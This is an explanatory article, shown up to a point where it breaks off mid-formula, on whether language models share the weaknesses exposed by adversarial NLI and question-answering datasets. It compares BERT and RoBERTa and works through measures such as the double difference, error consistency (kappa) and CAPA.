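# Whether Language Models Share the Weaknesses That Adversarial Data Exposes, and What the Differences Between BERT and RoBERTa Show

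## Adversarial datasets, and how BERT and RoBERTa differ

An adversarial dataset is a set of examples chosen because a particular language model gets them wrong. BERT is usually weaker than RoBERTa, a closely related model, but in *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found that BERT scored slightly higher on questions that people had written to defeat RoBERTa, while RoBERTa scored higher on those written to defeat BERT. The researchers took this as a hint that each class of model may have its own weaknesses. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had reported something similar on a different task in *Adversarial NLI*.

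Researchers build adversarial datasets because ordinary tests quickly become too easy as models improve. If the selected examples are hard for language models in general, a low score is evidence of a weakness they share. But the examples may be hard mainly for the adversary model, the model whose errors were used to select them. In that case, the score depends partly on which model was the adversary, and a newer model may score well without being much better at the task.

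### The two tasks

In natural language inference, a model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as an entailment if it follows from the premise, a contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, or neutral if it does neither. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

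Models are scored on accuracy. Guessing gives about 33% when the three labels are equally common, as they are in the test sets of Nie and colleagues. If a model scores well below that, either it makes systematic errors or someone chose the examples because the model got them wrong.

The right label also depends partly on convention. For example, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem in their corpus, SNLI, by tying both sentences in a pair to one photographed scene, but all five annotators still agreed on only 58% of the pairs they checked. SNLI has 570,000 pairs, with image captions as premises. A later corpus, MNLI, follows much the same procedure but takes its premises from a range of written and spoken English, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024).

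In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and must pick out the stretch of the passage that answers the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) collected more than 100,000 such questions from crowdworkers reading Wikipedia. For example, one passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

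Two scores are usual here, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for partial overlap: with P the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Both of the model's words are in the reference, so P = 1. The reference has four words once "the" is removed, and the model's answer contains two of them, so R = 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If a question has several references, the best match counts, and the dataset's F1 is the average over questions. Even people scored much lower on exact match (77.0%) than on F1 (86.8%) on the SQuAD test set, mostly because two readers marked slightly different stretches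 of text. Random guessing earned 1.3% exact match, compared with one third accuracy in inference.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and seeds

BERT learns in two stages. Devlin, Chang and colleagues describe the first, pretraining, in *BERT* (2018). The network trains on a large amount of plain text with two exercises that need no human labels. In the main exercise, the software picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the network has to predict the originals. If the software picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it usually replaces the word with a blank, but one time in ten it substitutes a random word such as "apple", and one time in ten it leaves the word unchanged. In the other exercise, next-sentence prediction, the network gets two pieces of text and has to predict whether the second really followed the first. A sentence about a man going to the store followed by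 one about him buying milk is a true pair, while the same sentence followed by a remark about penguins is a false one.

The result is a pretrained model, meaning a particular set of weights. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a task using labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues add a small output layer and keep adjusting all the weights. For inference, the new layer is a classifier over the three labels. For question answering, it consists of two learned vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. If T<sub>i</sub> is the network's vector for the i-th token, the stretch from token i to token j scores S·T<sub>i</sub> + E·T<sub>j</sub>. The model answers with the highest-scoring stretch in which j does not come before i.

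Pretraining takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Pretraining BERT-Large took four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, while fine-tuning it for any of the reported results takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU. Researchers therefore rarely repeat pretraining, though they often repeat fine-tuning.

A seed determines the random numbers used in a training run. In fine-tuning, it fixes the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Two runs with different seeds start from the same pretrained model and use the same data, but they produce different models that make somewhat different mistakes. Devlin and colleagues found BERT-Large unstable on small datasets, so they ran several restarts and kept the best one. Comparing ten fine-tuning seeds doesn't show how much a second pretraining run would have differed, because all ten runs start from the same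 pretrained model.

### Two ways to build adversarial data

In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new examples while they see a model's answers. For question answering, Bartolo and colleagues first trained an adversary model on SQuAD. An annotator then read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The model answered the same question, and the software computed the F1 between the two answers. A score above 40% counted as correct, so the model could answer "New York City" instead of "New York" without being marked wrong. The annotator kept trying until the model got a question wrong, and only questions it got wrong went into the dataset. Three other people later attempted each question in the development and test portions, and the team removed any question that none of them answered as its writer had.

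They ran the procedure with three adversaries in turn, BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, and gathered 12,000 questions with each. The resulting dataset, AdversarialQA, is split by adversary into the BiDAF set, the BERT set and the RoBERTa set. Each adversary has an exact match of zero on its own set by construction. Its F1 can be a little above zero, because an answer that slightly overlaps the correct one still counts as a loss for the model.

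Nie and colleagues collected examples for natural language inference in a similar way. Writers received a short text and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After each attempt, they saw the probability the model had given each label, which showed how close they had come to fooling it. They had up to five attempts in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each example that had fooled the model, a third broke ties, and the team discarded any still in dispute. The development and test sets contain only examples the model got wrong, but the training sets also include examples it got right.

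The adversary was BERT-Large in the first round (A1) and RoBERTa in the second and third (A2 and A3). The later rounds used several RoBERTa models fine-tuned with different seeds, and the software picked one at random for every turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single run. The RoBERTa adversaries were also fine-tuned on more data than BERT, including the examples from earlier rounds, and A3 added news, fiction and transcripts to the Wikipedia texts. Bartolo and colleagues trained all three of their adversaries on the same SQuAD questions, which makes their datasets easier to compare with one another.

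In adversarial filtering, an algorithm removes examples from an existing collection, without a writer interacting with the model. Typically, the algorithm trains the chosen model on part of the collection, tests it on the rest, deletes the examples that are easy for the model, and repeats the cycle on what is left. Bartolo and colleagues list SWAG and HellaSWAG among the datasets made this way. In both, the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text.

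Live collection and filtering probably expose different weaknesses. A writer who sees a trick work can use it again on the next passage, so live collection can concentrate on a blind spot, a kind of input on which a model errs systematically. A filter can only keep examples that are already in the dataset. Both methods select for examples the adversary gets wrong, so its poor score is expected, and the informative scores are those of the other models.

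### The models

*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, the oldest of the adversary models. Its recurrent layers process a text one word after another, and an attention step links the words of the question to those of the passage. It has about 2.6 million parameters. It starts with pretrained vectors for individual words, but the network itself has no language-model pretraining and learns only from question-answering examples.

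BERT and RoBERTa are transformer encoders, so in each layer every token can draw directly on every other token, to its left or its right. Google released BERT in 2018, and Facebook AI and the University of Washington released RoBERTa a year later. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found that BERT was "significantly undertrained" and presented their model as a replication of BERT with a better training procedure.

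Two other models serve as comparisons. XLNet, also from 2019, learns by predicting the words of a text in many different orders instead of filling in blanks. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) kept BERT's architecture almost unchanged but trained the network to spot which words of a text a small second network had replaced.

### BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large item by item

Architecture here means a network's layers and how they connect, and the training recipe is everything else that goes into making a model. Devlin and colleagues describe BERT and Liu and colleagues describe RoBERTa in enough detail for a fairly complete comparison.

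| | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Network | transformer encoder, 24 layers, 1,024 units wide, 16 attention heads | the same |
| Main exercise | recover hidden words | the same |
| Text | 16 GB: books and English Wikipedia | over 160 GB: the same, plus news (76 GB), web pages shared on Reddit (38 GB) and story-like web text (31 GB) |
| Masking | ten fixed patterns per sequence, each used about four times | a new pattern every time |
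| Next-sentence prediction | yes | no |
| Sequence length | 128 tokens for 90% of the steps, then 512 | up to 512 throughout |
| Batch size | 256 sequences | about 8,000 sequences |
| Steps | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Tokenizer | 30,000 word pieces | 50,000 pieces built from bytes |

RoBERTa trained for half as many steps as BERT, but each step covered about thirty times as many sequences, so it processed about 16 times as many in all. Compute estimates from Clark and colleagues give a similar ratio, about 17 to 1. The two models also use different tokenizers, which split text into pieces before the network processes it. BERT's splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". RoBERTa's works on bytes, so it can encode any string, whereas a vocabulary built from characters may have to mark some input as unknown.

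Liu and colleagues tested several of the changes separately on a smaller network, BERT-Base, and most of them barely changed the average scores. Redrawing the masks changed MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 84.0%, and F1 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes some unanswerable questions, from 78.3 to 78.7. Removing next-sentence prediction and packing the input with consecutive sentences raised MNLI accuracy from 84.0% to 84.7%. Devlin and colleagues had found that removing next-sentence prediction hurt performance, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the earlier test kept the paired input designed for it. With the number of passes over the text held equal, batches of 256, 2,000 and 8,000 sequences gave MNLI accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 84.6%. The byte-based tokenizer did slightly worse on some tasks, but Liu and colleagues adopted it for its coverage.

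At full size the gains were larger. BERT-Large scored 86.6% on MNLI, while RoBERTa-Large scored 89.0% after 100,000 steps of pretraining on roughly the same text. Adding more text raised the score to 89.3%, and training longer raised it to 90.0% at 300,000 steps and 90.2% at 500,000. Two thirds of the improvement therefore came before any text was added. That part of the improvement can't all be credited to masking or batch size, because even the 100,000-step model had processed about three times as many sequences as BERT-Large.

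Averages also don't show which examples a model fails on. A new tokenizer could fix some errors and introduce others without changing accuracy, and for adversarial data the particular errors matter.

The first row of the table is the one relevant to the talk of "model classes", and it shows that BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture. The nearest thing to a structural difference is RoBERTa's larger vocabulary, which needs a larger table of word-piece vectors and accounts for RoBERTa-Large's 355 million parameters against BERT-Large's 340 million. When these two models fail on different questions, architecture does not appear to be the reason. It could explain a difference between BiDAF and BERT, although BERT is also far larger and is the only one of the two that had any language-model pretraining.

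Nie and colleagues suggested that differences in training data might explain why BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa have different weaknesses. That fits the table, but so would other explanations, because BERT and RoBERTa also differ in their tokenizers, training tasks and amount of training. The differences in weaknesses could also be due to chance, since each name stands for a single pretrained model and a second run of the same recipe might have had other weaknesses. Separating these possibilities takes controlled studies that vary one factor at a time.

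## Four explanations of why models fail differently

The BERT and RoBERTa results have four possible explanations. The most obvious is that each model has its own blind spots. Alternatively, the models may share most of their weaknesses, and the reversal may be a small exception. Their training recipes may also have left them with different gaps. Or the reversal may come from how researchers build adversarial data, because a test built from one model's errors puts that model at a disadvantage.

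### Shared weaknesses

Models that learn from the same data can pick up the same misleading cues. For example, people who write contradictions often use words such as "not", so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds one. One test for this adds "and false is not true" to the end of each hypothesis, which doesn't change what follows from the premise but pushes models towards the wrong label. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) ran this test on two networks with different designs, and both lost accuracy.

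*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) develops this explanation for image classifiers. Two networks trained on similar data can use the same shortcuts, so they may end up with similar solutions. A more flexible architecture wouldn't help much, because it can use the shortcuts too. The researchers tested two predictions that follow from this explanation using error consistency, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected from their accuracies alone and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

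One prediction was that two different networks trained on the same photographs would make more similar errors than two copies of one network trained on very different datasets. On sketches, the networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had an error consistency of 0.74. Two copies of ResNet-50 had 0.44 when one was trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings. The gap was wider on stylized images (0.56 against 0.09) and small on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67). The other prediction was that ResNet-50 would agree more with a vision transformer, which is a flexible network, than with BagNet-9, which is restricted to small patches of the image. It did on all five image sets, though on one the difference was only 0.04.

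*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) makes the most direct claim that language models share weaknesses. Under the heading "Different Models Make Similar Mistakes", it compares the predictions of twelve models on the Adversarial NLI development sets. The answers of five models, including two versions of XLNet, agreed strongly with one another but correlated negatively with the correct labels, so these models were largely agreeing on wrong answers. Their answers also correlated negatively with those of the RoBERTa models, so the result supports a large cluster of shared mistakes that excludes RoBERTa. The same kinds of example were hardest for all the models, first those that depend on working out who or what a word refers to, then those that involve linguistic tricks and outside knowledge. This is better evidence of weaknesses common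 to all of them.

Nie and colleagues also wrote that their annotators had found weaknesses general to a "model class", but they meant something narrower. The RoBERTa runs used to collect A2 and A3 scored well below chance as a group, which is good evidence that they shared weaknesses. But all of them started from the same pretrained RoBERTa, so their scores don't show that BERT has those weaknesses too.

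Recent work on much larger models gives the shared explanation more support. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is higher among accurate models. It is also higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so these results don't rule out weaknesses specific to a group of models.

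Models can share errors without having learned the same cue. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023), image networks that had learned more of the same features generally shared more errors, but some pairs with few features in common still made similar mistakes. The test items may also cause shared errors. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found that many images in a standard test were either easy for every network or too hard for all of them. Changing the architecture altered the pattern of errors about as little as small random variations in the hardware's calculations did. Similarly, language models would all fail a question with a wrong answer key, whatever they had learned.

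If models mostly share the same weaknesses, data written against one model should be hard for all of them, and the generally stronger model should still perform better. RoBERTa should therefore beat BERT on the RoBERTa set by roughly its usual margin, but the reversal contradicts this prediction.

### Inherent weaknesses

Bartolo and colleagues suggested that there "may exist weaknesses inherent to each model class", because BERT still did slightly better than RoBERTa on the RoBERTa set after extra training. They had fine-tuned each model on SQuAD together with the training questions from all three adversarial sets, including 10,000 questions of the kind RoBERTa had previously got wrong.

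The idea of an inherent weakness goes back to Liu, Schwartz and Smith, who distinguished two reasons why a model might fail on a hard dataset. A dataset weakness is a gap in the data the model learned from. A model weakness is an inability of a whole family of models to handle some kind of language. To tell them apart, the researchers continued training a model on a small number of the hard examples, with three main outcomes in mind:

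- If the model soon does well on the hard data and keeps its score on the original data, the original data lacked variety.
- If neither score changes, the weakness is in the model.
- If the score on the original data falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, and the result says less about the model.

All three outcomes occurred. On the test with "and false is not true", further training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap for one of the networks. Further training barely helped with misspelled words, even for a version of that network that also processed words letter by letter. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap but lowered the score on ordinary data. The network had probably not learned arithmetic, since a program with three simple rules could score above 80% on that test.

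By this standard, most of the weakness that AdversarialQA exposed in BERT and RoBERTa need not be inherent. When Bartolo and colleagues added adversarial questions to the training data, both models improved considerably on the adversarial tests and lost almost nothing on SQuAD. This seems to show a gap in SQuAD, and only the remaining difficulty might reflect a weakness in the models. The evidence of an inherent weakness is clearer for BiDAF, which didn't improve on questions written against it even when it was trained only on such questions. The researchers inferred an "inherent limitation" in what BiDAF can learn.

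The explanation also depends on what counts as a model class. The networks that Liu, Schwartz and Smith compared had different architectures, as do BiDAF and BERT. BERT and RoBERTa share an architecture, so a weakness that distinguishes them must belong to a class narrower than architecture. The papers use these terms loosely. Nie and colleagues call BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet different "model architectures", but use "model class" for a group of runs from one pretrained model.

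The explanation therefore has two versions. In the architectural version, any network with the same structure has the weakness, regardless of its training. In the other version, the weakness belongs to one pretrained model. It would persist across fine-tuning seeds, but a model from a second pretraining run might not have it. This second version is a much weaker claim, because "inherent" means only that the weakness was there before fine-tuning began. It is also the only version that could apply to BERT and RoBERTa.

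### The training recipe

After BERT and XLNet outscored the RoBERTa adversaries on A2 and A3, Nie and colleagues suggested that models fail differently "possibly as a function of their training data". They pointed out that each model's pretraining text might or might not have contained the information needed to avoid a particular error.

In one of their examples, the premise mentions the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the hypothesis is that another individual "laid waste to" him. The writer labeled the pair entailment, but BERT predicted neutral, and the writer suspected that BERT didn't recognize the phrase. A model with more examples of the phrase in its pretraining data might have predicted the correct label.

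Missing text can explain at most half of the reversal, though. RoBERTa's pretraining text includes BERT's, so BERT may lack information that RoBERTa has, but the opposite is unlikely. If the pretraining recipe explains why RoBERTa fails where BERT succeeds, the cause must be something other than missing text. The extra web text might have taught RoBERTa misleading associations. BERT, unlike RoBERTa, was trained on next-sentence prediction, which might have given it useful practice in comparing two texts. The different tokenizers might make different names and numbers hard to process. Each of these conjectures could be tested by changing one part of the recipe and pretraining again.

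Nie and colleagues also thought that more examples alone could not fix RoBERTa's weaknesses, which would suggest a cause that precedes fine-tuning. But their comparison was uneven, because the BERT and XLNet models had trained on examples from all three rounds, while each RoBERTa adversary had trained only on examples from earlier rounds. That additional training may explain some of the difference.

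The image experiments by Geirhos and colleagues fit both the recipe explanation and the shared one, since changing the training data altered a network's errors more than changing the network did. They also tested networks trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels, and these performed unusually well on some kinds of distorted images. Networks trained with labels did just as well when their training images were cropped, recoloured and blurred in the same way, so the advantage came from how the data was prepared rather than from the training objective.

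If errors come from the training data, models should share weaknesses to the extent that they share data. The question-answering versions of BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on the same questions and pretrained on some of the same text, so they should have many weaknesses in common and a few of their own.

### Selection

A test can produce the reversal even when neither model has a systematic weakness. Suppose models X and Y each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. On a test made of the questions X got wrong, X scores 0% and Y scores 50%. On a test made of the questions Y got wrong, the scores are reversed. Each model looks weak on the data built against it, although both are equally accurate and their errors may follow no pattern.

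Suppose someone retrains X with a new seed, and the new version repeats 150 of the 200 old errors. It scores 25% on the test made of X's errors, which is better than the original but still worse than Y. Retraining removes only part of the disadvantage because two runs from the same pretrained model share more errors than two unrelated models do.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, base a general argument against adversarial benchmarks on this kind of effect. They hold that a higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task. On a test made of one model's errors, a new model can score higher by making fewer errors than that model (the adversary) or just by making different ones. The different errors don't lower its score, because the test excludes the questions that would reveal them, which the adversary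 answered correctly. Researchers then have an incentive to develop models that are "different without being better". A developer could even pretrain a model on text chosen to avoid everything the adversary had learned from, to minimize the overlap between the two models' mistakes.

Bowman and Dahl also argue that such a test can leave out whole areas of the task. If the adversary handles negation well, few questions about negation will get into the test, and a later model that handles it badly won't be penalized. The criticism covers both filtering and model-in-the-loop collection. They do see a use for contests that compare how hard it is to find valid examples that defeat different systems. Bartolo and colleagues recorded a similar measure while collecting their data, and found that annotators succeeded slightly less often against RoBERTa than against BERT. By that measure RoBERTa was a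 little stronger, even though it did worse on the questions that defeated it.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the selection explanation with 18 adversary models. Filtering generally made the data harder for all the models, but especially for those fine-tuned from the adversary's own pretrained weights, so shared weaknesses and selection evidently both contributed to the difficulty. They saw signs of the same pattern in Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA but drew no firm conclusion there, because the models they evaluated included only two of the adversaries, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large.

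When people write the examples, selection can also exaggerate a real weakness. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that annotators may focus on a few of a model's properties. If a writer discovers that RoBERTa struggles with a certain way of comparing dates and writes fifty questions that use it, the weakness is real, but the score will greatly overstate how much it matters in ordinary use.

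Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) responded to these objections in *Dynabench*, which presents a platform for collecting adversarial data continuously. They accepted that the examples might depend too heavily on the adversary, but did not think this was a serious problem yet because results on Adversarial NLI didn't differ dramatically between models. If it became one, they would use a group of adversaries with many architectures and several seeds. They conceded that this group could stand in for future models only if the adversaries were already reasonably good at the task.

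That reply is stronger as a defence of adversarial data in general than as an answer about BERT and RoBERTa. If models mostly find the same examples hard, a dataset can be a useful test even if it is somewhat unfair to the model it was collected against. But the gap between BERT and RoBERTa on the RoBERTa set is small, and even a modest selection effect could reverse it.

### What each explanation predicts

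The table gives the expected scores on data built against one adversary, assuming all the models are about equally good on ordinary data. "Higher" means higher than the retrained adversary's score.

| Explanation | Adversary | Adversary retrained with a new seed | Same architecture, different recipe | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weaknesses | near zero | low | low | low |
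| Inherent to the architecture | near zero | low | low | higher |
| Inherent to the pretrained model | near zero | low | higher | higher |
| Training recipe | near zero | low | higher | low with the adversary's recipe, higher with another |
| Selection | near zero | partly recovered | higher | higher |

For data built against RoBERTa, BERT is the model with the same architecture but a different training recipe. BiDAF has a different architecture, but it is so much weaker in general that we can't learn much about the last column from its low scores.

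Several of these explanations can be true together. Models could share most errors while a few depend on the training recipe, and selection could then enlarge the difference. Selection requires some difference to begin with, because if two models made exactly the same errors, it wouldn't matter which was the adversary. The recipe might explain that initial difference, but selection doesn't. The explanations conflict only in their strong versions. If models share nearly all weaknesses, few can be inherent to one model, and if selection accounts for the whole reversal, the reversal is no evidence that either model has a special weakness.

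Much therefore depends on the size of the selection effect. Retraining the adversary partly measures this, because the more its score recovers, the more of the original errors were accidents of one run. Data that neither model helped to select would provide a better check. If RoBERTa really is worse than BERT at some kind of question, it should also be worse at questions of that kind that people wrote without a model or against a third model, whereas a gap produced by selection alone should disappear on those questions.

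Further training separates the explanations less cleanly. A weakness caused by gaps in the fine-tuning data should shrink when a model trains on examples of the missing kind, and an inherent one should remain. But a weakness that remains could also come from the pretraining recipe, because a few thousand extra questions can't replace what a model did or didn't learn from billions of words. Selection could explain it too, since the newly trained models start from the same pretrained weights as the adversaries. In the experiment by Bartolo and colleagues, the reversal survived further training, which is evidence against a simple shortage of adversarial training data but is compatible with the other explanations.

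The remaining disagreement is whether weaknesses depend on the architecture or the recipe. Researchers can test this by varying one of the two and seeing which models share weaknesses. For BERT and RoBERTa, it is harder to separate the effects of the recipe from the chance effects of a single pretraining run. If the recipe is responsible, a second RoBERTa pretrained from scratch in the same way should have the same weaknesses as the first.

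## How shared and model-specific failures are measured

Evidence for any of the four explanations starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each adversary's data. AdversarialQA has three models and three datasets, so its table has nine cells. Phang and colleagues built a much larger one. They filtered four datasets with each of their 18 adversary models and scored all 18 models on the remaining examples, averaging over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs. They trained the scored version of each model separately from the version that did the filtering, so no model automatically scored zero on the data it had filtered.

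### The double difference

A low score in one cell is hard to interpret. The model may be weak in general, the data may be hard for everyone, or the model may have particular trouble with that data. Take two invented models, X and Y, with these accuracies:

| | Data built against X | Data built against Y | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 25% | 70% |
| Y | 48% | 31% | 80% |

Y does better in every column, so there is no reversal. Its drop from 48% on X's data to 31% on its own looks like a serious weakness, but X also drops by 5 points, so the second dataset is probably harder for both. The double difference allows for gaps in skill and in difficulty at once. Write s(m, a) for the score of model m on the data built against a. Then

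D = [s(Y, X) − s(X, X)] − [s(Y, Y) − s(X, Y)].

Y leads by 18 points on X's data and by 6 points on its own, so D is 12 points.

To see why this works, suppose each score is the sum of the model's general skill, the dataset's general easiness, and an adjustment for that model on that dataset. Easiness is the same for both models, so it cancels inside each bracket. The difference in skill is the same in both brackets, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving only the adjustments. If the only adjustments are each model's penalty on its own data, D is the sum of the two penalties. We can divide D between the models using the ordinary data, where Y leads by 10 points. X is therefore 8 points worse than expected on its own data, and Y is 4 points worse on its own.

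In an asymmetric failure, each model scores lower than the other on the data built against it, which a positive D alone doesn't establish. A positive D also doesn't prove that a model has a blind spot, because selecting the questions a model got wrong can produce one by itself. For example, if two models each fail 200 of 1,000 questions, 100 of them in common, and each dataset consists of one model's errors, D is 100 points.

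The subtraction is also valid only if a point of accuracy means the same at every level of difficulty, and it doesn't when models are close to guessing. On the full MNLI development set, the weakest model that Phang and colleagues tested scored 60.2% and RoBERTa-Large scored 89.6%. After filtering with the strongest adversaries, every model scored between about 35% and 45%, and guessing gives 33%. The 29-point lead therefore had to shrink by at least about 19 points, to about 10 points or less, even without any model-specific weakness. The models' ranking also became unstable, because a few more correct answers could move a model several places.

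BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large have much closer scores on the same full set, 85.5% and 89.6%, so compression of this kind could shift the gap between them by about four points at most. It can erase a lead but not reverse it, so a reversal needs some other cause, such as selection, chance or a real difference in weaknesses.

### Error consistency

Overall scores don't show whether two models fail on the same items. Two models with 50% accuracy might miss the same questions or have no errors in common. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to measure this overlap, and used it to compare image classifiers with one another and with people. Calculating error consistency requires only a record of which items each model got right.

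Suppose X has an accuracy of 80% and Y an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 items, and they have 150 errors in common. The counts are then:

| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X right | 650 | 150 |
| X wrong | 50 | 150 |

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, here (650 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.80. That sounds high, but two fairly accurate models will often both be right by chance. If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the accuracies and the errors are independent, the expected agreement is

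c<sub>exp</sub> = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>).

In the example this is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Independent models would have had only 60 errors in common, instead of 150. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47.

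This value is closer to the maximum than it looks, because κ can't reach 1 for these two models. Y makes 100 more errors than X, so they must disagree on at least 100 items. Observed agreement therefore can't exceed 0.90, and κ can't exceed 0.74. A low κ between a strong model and a weak one may mostly reflect their difference in accuracy.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two models of equal accuracy. If the second model copied the first model's result on some items and was right or wrong independently on the rest, κ would be the share of items it copied. When the accuracies differ, the share also depends on which model copies. In the example, Y would have to copy 56% of X's results, or X would have to copy 43% of Y's.

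A high κ doesn't prove that two models work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different steps. They treat similar errors as necessary for a similar strategy, but not sufficient. The highest κ they found on line drawings was 0.793, between two image networks with different connections and very different depths (18 and 121 layers). On another set of images, two people had an average κ of 0.33, while the network ResNet-50 and a person had 0.07.

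Estimates of κ are also noisy. Klein and colleagues measured the noise by bootstrapping. They repeatedly resampled the items with replacement, recalculated κ each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Even with 400 items, the interval was about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed a comparison of 52 image networks with people, every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of about 75%. Adversarial datasets rarely meet the second condition because they are designed to push accuracy far below 75%.

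### Why kappa fails on an adversary's own data

Kappa carries no information at all on a dataset where the original adversary gets every item wrong. Set p<sub>1</sub> = 0. The other model agrees with the adversary exactly when it is also wrong, so observed agreement is 1 − p<sub>2</sub>. Expected agreement is

0 × p<sub>2</sub> + 1 × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) = 1 − p<sub>2</sub>.

Observed agreement and chance agreement are equal, so the numerator of κ is zero. The denominator is 1 − (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) = p<sub>2</sub>. If the other model gets anything right, κ is zero. If it also gets everything wrong, κ is 0/0, which is undefined. A near copy of the adversary and an unrelated model therefore both get a κ of zero, provided each answers at least one item correctly.

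A retrained adversary usually gets some items right, so κ can be calculated again, but its possible range is narrow. If the retrained adversary scores 10% and the other model scores 40%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even when their errors overlap as much as possible.

Selection can also change the sign of κ. In the earlier example, two models each fail 200 of 1,000 questions, 100 of them in common. On all 1,000 questions, observed agreement is 0.80, expected agreement is 0.68, and κ is 0.38. If we keep only the 300 questions that at least one model failed, each model is right on a different 100, and κ falls to −0.50. It falls because the filter removes the 700 questions that both models answered correctly. Pooling data built against BERT with data built against RoBERTa could have a similar effect, and may account for some of the negative correlations that Williams and colleagues found between the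 RoBERTa models and others on Adversarial NLI.

Similarity is therefore best measured on data selected without using either model, such as the ordinary development sets of MNLI or SQuAD. However, these sets may contain few items of the kind that annotators used to defeat the models. Two models could make similar errors on SQuAD and still differ on a rare type of question that appears mainly in adversarial data.

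### Which wrong answer the models give

Error consistency treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one answers "neutral" and the other "contradiction". The simplest refinement is to count how often two models give the same wrong answer among the items both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses this measure because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

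Two models that both answer a question wrongly can pick the same wrong answer by chance, so their agreement rate has to be compared with a baseline. A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, and two models that choose among them evenly and independently agree 1/(k − 1) of the time. This baseline is one half for natural language inference, which has three labels, and one third for questions with four options. One of the test sets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has between three and ten options per question, and its average baseline is 0.127. The agreement rates of large language models are well above these baselines.

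It is unrealistic, however, to assume that models spread their wrong answers evenly across the wrong options. Suppose one wrong option is tempting, and each model, when it errs, independently picks it 60% of the time and the other two wrong options 20% each. Two models will then agree on 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 44% of their common errors, well above one third, because of how the question was written. A mistake in the answer key would raise agreement further.

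Unlike κ, this measure works on data where the original adversary fails every item, because it compares the adversary's wrong answers with the other model's. But it ignores how many items both models get wrong. If there were only five such items and the models gave the same wrong answer on each, they would score 100%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two approaches in a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. They used it to show that the mistakes of language models become more similar as the models become more capable. CAPA has the same form as κ but redefines both kinds of agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. Observed agreement is the average over all N questions:

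c<sub>obs</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>questions</sub> Σ<sub>options</sub> p<sub>1</sub>(option) × p<sub>2</sub>(option).

This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For expected agreement, let q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If every question has k options,

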